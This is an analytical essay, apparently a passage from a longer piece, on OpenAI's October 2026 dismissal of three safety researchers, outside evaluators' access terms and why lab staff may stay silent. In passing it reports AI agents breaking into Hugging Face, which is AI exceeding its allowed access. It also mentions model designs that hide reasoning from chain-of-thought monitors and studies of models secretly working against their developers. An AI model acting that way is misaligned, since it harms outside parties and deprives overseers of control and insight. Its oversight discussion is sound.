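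Staff also knew that OpenAI had dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that spring. He says the company used a pretext to punish him for taking security concerns to the board. The AI newsletter thezvi summarised his account in *OpenAI #8* but warned that it was only one side of the story.

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed its vice-president of product policy, according to the Wall Street Journal. She had opposed a plan to allow erotic conversations with ChatGPT, partly because she doubted the safeguards for children. The stated reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation false, while OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. A colleague who knew only these two accounts could not tell whether objecting had been dangerous, and might have become more careful about raising objections just in case.

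### What a count of signatures tells people

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More than a thousand employees of leading labs then signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced AI so that safety work could catch up. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, the OpenAI researcher Jasmine Wang had coined the word "pacing" for this idea. In a later post quoted by thezvi, she put the number of signatories at 1,386 and guessed that they were 8–10% of all employees at the leading labs.

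A public count can create common knowledge that private conversations cannot. Suppose an engineer has spoken to twenty colleagues, one at a time, and fifteen of them want slower development. She knows there is support, but each of the fifteen may still feel nearly alone. If they all sign a public letter, each can see the total and knows that the others can see it too. The poll in the San Diego experiment probably worked the same way.

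Where signing is unusual, a signature can also be better evidence than a survey answer, because someone who signs under her own name takes a small risk. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign after it had removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Aschenbrenner refused to sign. When nearly everyone signs, those who refuse stand out, so some people may sign under pressure. Wang guesses that at most a tenth of the labs' staff signed "Pacing the Frontier", so there was probably less pressure to sign it.

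Her guess implies that the labs employed between about 13,900 and 17,300 people. If that total includes sales and office staff, the share of researchers who signed could be much higher than a tenth. If signatures were spread evenly, an engineer with nine close colleagues would have a 53–61% chance that at least one of them had signed. Signatures were probably clustered, so some safety teams may have had several signatories while entire departments had none.

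The figure is a minimum for how many people were willing to support slower development publicly. The other 90% did not necessarily disagree, since some may have feared signing, disliked the wording or never seen the letter. The figure also doesn't show how many signatories would confirm a colleague's report, because they had asked for a change that would affect every lab and had accused no manager of anything. Nobody knows where the tipping point for reporting at a lab lies, so it tells us little that a tenth is well below the quarter that Centola's confederates needed in the naming game.

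In September, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed the idea of pacing. Employees who had hesitated to sign in July then had good reason to think holding that opinion was acceptable. It was less clear whether they could act on it in their daily work, for example by helping outsiders investigate their own company.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October, news outlets reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI did not name them at first. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) appeared the same day, so many employees probably saw that interpretation before they heard either side's full account.

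The three were Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, written by Wall Street Journal reporters and published in Hindustan Times. Balesni and Korbak specialised in monitoring a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out while working on a problem. Researchers read this text for signs that a model is planning something harmful. Over the summer, both men worried that new designs would let models reason for longer without writing their reasoning down.

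Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel with about two dozen members, including OpenAI's chief scientist. In August Balesni and others wrote a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

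Korbak had a different reason to talk to Greenblatt. OpenAI had let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigate the Hugging Face incident, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help. Korbak was the technical contact for the investigation. The two communicated through OpenAI's internal system and through Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's latest model used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks, OpenAI announced an inquiry into the leak. Its security team called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had set their Signal messages to the outside researcher to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

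In an NPR report carried by KJZZ, Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked secrets. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email.

On 8 October the fired researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. In extracts quoted by Engadget (*Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*), they say they had kept to "the working norms of the time" and worry that those norms "are shifting". They say OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had left former colleagues "afraid to speak".

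OpenAI replied the next day in a statement that the Financial Express reproduces. The company said the three had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that its inquiry had found a significant breach of trust beyond what their letter described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

Neither side disputes that the three worked on safety, that OpenAI dismissed them after an internal investigation, or that they had criticised some of the industry's choices while they worked there. The two sides disagree on most of what matters for judging the dismissals.

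| | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account | Not publicly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | OpenAI punished them for safety advocacy or outside contacts, and its reasons were pretexts | They broke policies more than once; raising concerns was not the reason | The evidence for each breach |
| Confidential information | They never gave any to outsiders | They mishandled it, and not only in work with an outside evaluator | What the information was |
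| Signal | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice | The app was not approved, but this was not the sole reason | Whether others used it and kept their jobs |
| The executive's email | Wang had access from earlier recruiting work, opened a message by mistake and reported it at once | The access itself was not a problem | What OpenAI objected to in her case |
| The leak to The Information | None of them was the source | It was the subject of an internal inquiry | Who the source was |

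Greenblatt also denies being the source. Korbak has said that "talking to METR" was his job, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Both men could be telling the truth even if OpenAI's rules forbade the way they communicated, because someone allowed to talk to an outsider can still use a forbidden channel.

The three raised concerns internally, but the designs that worried them were not obviously illegal or against company policy, and they deny having disclosed secrets to anyone. Although many commentators have called them whistleblowers, their case is a better example of internal disagreement about risk, and of confusion over contact with outsiders, than of exposing wrongdoing. It can still deter people who have seen wrongdoing, because they would have to use some of the same channels.

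### How much a colleague can infer

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI thought, before October, that there was a 20% chance her employer would dismiss people for safety advocacy. She then reads the company's statement, which doesn't say what the three did. She thinks a company that had retaliated would be vague 90% of the time, and one with good reasons for the dismissals would be vague 60% of the time, because of privacy and legal advice. The vagueness should therefore raise her estimate only to 27%.

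She also knows that all three were outspoken. If she thinks a company that retaliates is four times as likely as an innocent one to dismiss three such people at once, her estimate rises to 60%. But people who work closely with outside evaluators also have more opportunities to break rules about outsiders. If she therefore thinks the dismissals are only twice as likely at a company that retaliates, her estimate rises only to 43%. Two sensible colleagues with the same information could disagree about how much more likely they are.

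Another reason for suspicion, according to Wiblin in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, is that each researcher reported a different explanation although the meetings were simultaneous. Different explanations would be odd if all three had done the same thing, but less so if one leak inquiry had uncovered three separate problems.

The engineer's silence would be harmful even if OpenAI's account is completely accurate. The company may have good reasons not to publish evidence against former employees, but without it, their colleagues cannot tell what to avoid. An employee who believes the three broke a serious rule, but doesn't know which, might stop talking to evaluators altogether. thezvi argues that OpenAI can now reassure people only by making a sacrifice or sending some other credible signal, since any company would claim to welcome criticism.

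### Pressure from politicians

Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman on 29 October. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that they wanted him to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November for answers to 11 sets of questions, including what the three researchers had shared and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. Detailed answers would let staff judge the case for themselves, but public ones might expose private information about the researchers.

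The letter also cites a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. If this is right, two people reported a danger and the company did not act on it. Colleagues who heard about the exchange could conclude that reporting was pointless, even if they weren't afraid to speak up.

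California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over its testing of AI models. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he blames the hack on an "internal culture" that put growth and speed before safety. OpenAI replied that every major lab had found the same problem and that the lawsuit singled OpenAI out. The case could matter to employees largely regardless of its outcome. If internal warnings become evidence in court, people who wrote them down will have proof that they spoke up, and managers will have more reason to answer them carefully.

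### Rules for talking to outsiders

In their letter, the dismissed researchers ask OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A useful rule would name the approved organisations and channels, list the subjects that need permission, and specify who can give that permission and how quickly. It would also specify what happens to someone who makes an honest mistake.

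Vague rules deter careful people most. Suppose a researcher would lose $3 million in pay and shares if OpenAI dismissed her. If she thinks an ordinary conversation with an evaluator carries a 2% risk of dismissal because she might misread the rules, her expected loss from each conversation is $60,000. A written rule that cuts the risk to 0.1% reduces that loss to $3,000. The larger expected loss could keep her quiet even if she doesn't fear a malicious manager.

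Anthropic announced a more open arrangement in October. It agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access", including office space, hardware and internal systems. It also told its employees that they should share information with METR, except in certain categories. This reverses the usual presumption that employees need permission to share information with outsiders.

One of the exceptions is model architectures, the basic designs of the company's models, which Anthropic considers especially likely to leak. This exception is commercially understandable, but the dispute at OpenAI began with a concern about architectures that make a model's reasoning harder to read. An Anthropic employee with the same concern could describe only the design's effects, such as how much of the model's reasoning people could still check, and not the design.

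OpenAI also ran a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Redactions can protect real secrets, but if a concern that an employee raised with an evaluator is missing from a redacted report, she cannot tell whether the evaluator rejected it, ran out of time or included it in a passage that was redacted.

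### Evaluators as a channel for reports

An outside evaluator can help an employee who doubts that her colleagues will confirm what she saw. If the engineer tells METR about the missing test result and METR can read the test logs, it doesn't need either of her colleagues to remember the test, and her manager can't dismiss the matter as one person's word against another's. METR's staff also have no careers at OpenAI to protect, although METR may want OpenAI to invite it back.

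Outside evaluators also need help from employees. METR and Redwood's investigators had only six days on site to examine the Hugging Face incident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. An employee who could tell them where to look might have saved them much of that time.

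On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors will get some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. Altman had promised "employee level" access in September, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that.

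The assessors can receive reports only from people who are allowed to talk to them. Under Apollo's terms, as described in a longer copy of NPR's report posted on HeadTopics, OpenAI approves a list of employees in advance, and if anyone else contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group called Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

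Under these terms, OpenAI learns when an unlisted employee approaches Apollo. She is in the same position as the witness in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, whose manager knows she talked once an investigation starts. The assessors could protect her by also interviewing employees at random. If they meet 36 employees chosen by lot and four who asked to see them, someone who knows all 40 names has a one-in-ten chance of picking out a person who asked. For this to work, the assessors would have to choose the names themselves and keep the requests private.

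Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may publish something an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. If Apollo can't establish an allegation independently, OpenAI can keep it out of the report by refusing to confirm it, but Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. In Ercole's model, by contrast, a manager can record a report as unsubstantiated without revealing that nobody investigated it.

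Even this channel covers only part of what an employee might want to report. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR's first assessment concerns misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type. According to thezvi, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The concern of the engineer with the missing test result might therefore fall outside what any of them covers.

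All three dismissed researchers criticised these terms. Balesni said that in his last week at OpenAI he had seen outside evaluators bargaining over small improvements in access. He said he had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, and that nobody had a good answer.

### Fear of dismissal or doubt about colleagues

The simplest explanation for any silence after October is that people do not want to lose their jobs. If that is the only reason, they would keep quiet whatever they expected of each other, whereas in the self-fulfilling account their silence depends on those expectations.

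The engineer's payoffs show how silence could outlast its original cause. She needs a 60% chance of support before she will report. Suppose she put the chance at 70% in September and would have reported. The dismissals then raise her possible loss from 6 to 16, so she needs an 80% chance and keeps quiet. If new rules later bring the loss back to 6, she would again be willing to report if she still saw a 70% chance of support. But after a winter of watching her colleagues say nothing, she may put it at 40% and keep quiet even with the loss back at 6.

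| | If the cause is plain fear of dismissal | If silence has become self-fulfilling |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff not involved in the case | People in similar jobs, or with outside contacts, go quiet | People with little to fear go quiet too, especially where their teammates have |
| Other labs | Reporting changes only if staff think their own managers would act the same way | Reporting can fall without any change in staff's view of their managers, if they expect less support from colleagues |
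| After clear and credible rules | Reporting recovers soon | Reporting stays low until staff see or hear of colleagues who report |

The evidence about uninvolved staff fits both columns. Korbak said colleagues were telling him they were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He is a party to the dispute and may hear mainly from people who agree with him. Fear alone would also explain what they told him. Soon after the dismissals, thezvi noted that people at OpenAI had not commented on the case. They may have been frightened, their lawyers may have told them not to discuss it, or they may have thought the company was right.

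There are warnings about other labs but no measurements. Researchers at different companies know each other, sign the same letters and write papers together, so an Anthropic employee's reference network may include people at OpenAI, and expectations could spread between the companies. But Anthropic opened its systems to METR in the same month, which should have had the opposite effect on its own staff, so a fall in reporting at Google DeepMind or Meta would be easier to interpret.

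The prediction about recovery has not been properly tested either. It concerns rules that make reporting both safer and clearer. OpenAI's terms for the four assessors are more explicit than what came before, but they restrict conversations that an employee might want to have. If few people approach the assessors, both accounts can explain it.

People's fear of dismissal may depend on how many colleagues they expect to speak up. According to Wiblin, AI companies worry that their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire the people they need. If so, a company would find it much harder to dismiss three researchers when 300 colleagues publicly support them.

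The case of the two employees who warned about monitoring suggests another explanation. They spoke up and, according to the House Democrats, got a reply that put the schedule first. If replies like that are why staff now keep quiet, neither job protection nor news about colleagues will help much. Managers would have to delay a test at an employee's request and tell the rest of the staff why.

### Critics who kept talking

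The theory has to explain why so many lab employees criticised their companies openly in 2026. Before his dismissal, Korbak posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Balesni wrote while working at OpenAI that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning. Employees in a workplace stuck in silence would not write many posts like these, so the labs had not reached that point by the autumn.

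But criticising a lab in public is different from reporting specific wrongdoing. Balesni's estimate disclosed no secret, accused no colleague, and was close to what executives say themselves. Wiblin notes that Amodei has put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%. An employee may be comfortable sharing such an opinion but unwilling to tell anyone that her manager removed a failed test from a report. The norm of voicing opinions could therefore stay strong while the norm of reporting wrongdoing collapsed, and outsiders would see only the opinions.

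People also cannot object to something they don't know about. Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal law that Wiblin thinks would have made it hard for governments to stop a dangerous AI project. He argues that the secrecy made it very hard for insiders to object. The company promised to rewrite part of the draft after outsiders criticised it. Any silence among Anthropic's staff before then would be weak evidence of whether they were afraid or what they expected of each other.

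Internal reporting is harder to observe because no lab publishes how many reports it receives. If reports at OpenAI fell from 40 in the third quarter of 2026 to 15 in the fourth, only the company would know. The fall would also be ambiguous, since staff might have taken their concerns to the new assessors instead, or the summer's incidents might have produced unusually many reports in the third quarter.

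METR is well placed to collect better evidence because it has agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic. It could survey staff at each company anonymously, asking whether they would tell an evaluator about a missing test result, what they think would happen to them if they did, and how many of their colleagues they think would do the same. If OpenAI then issued clear and generous rules, METR could repeat the survey a few months later. Fear would be the better explanation if willingness to report recovered as soon as staff felt safe. If they felt safe but still kept quiet and expected their colleagues to do the same, that would be the first direct evidence from an AI lab for the self-fulfilling account.
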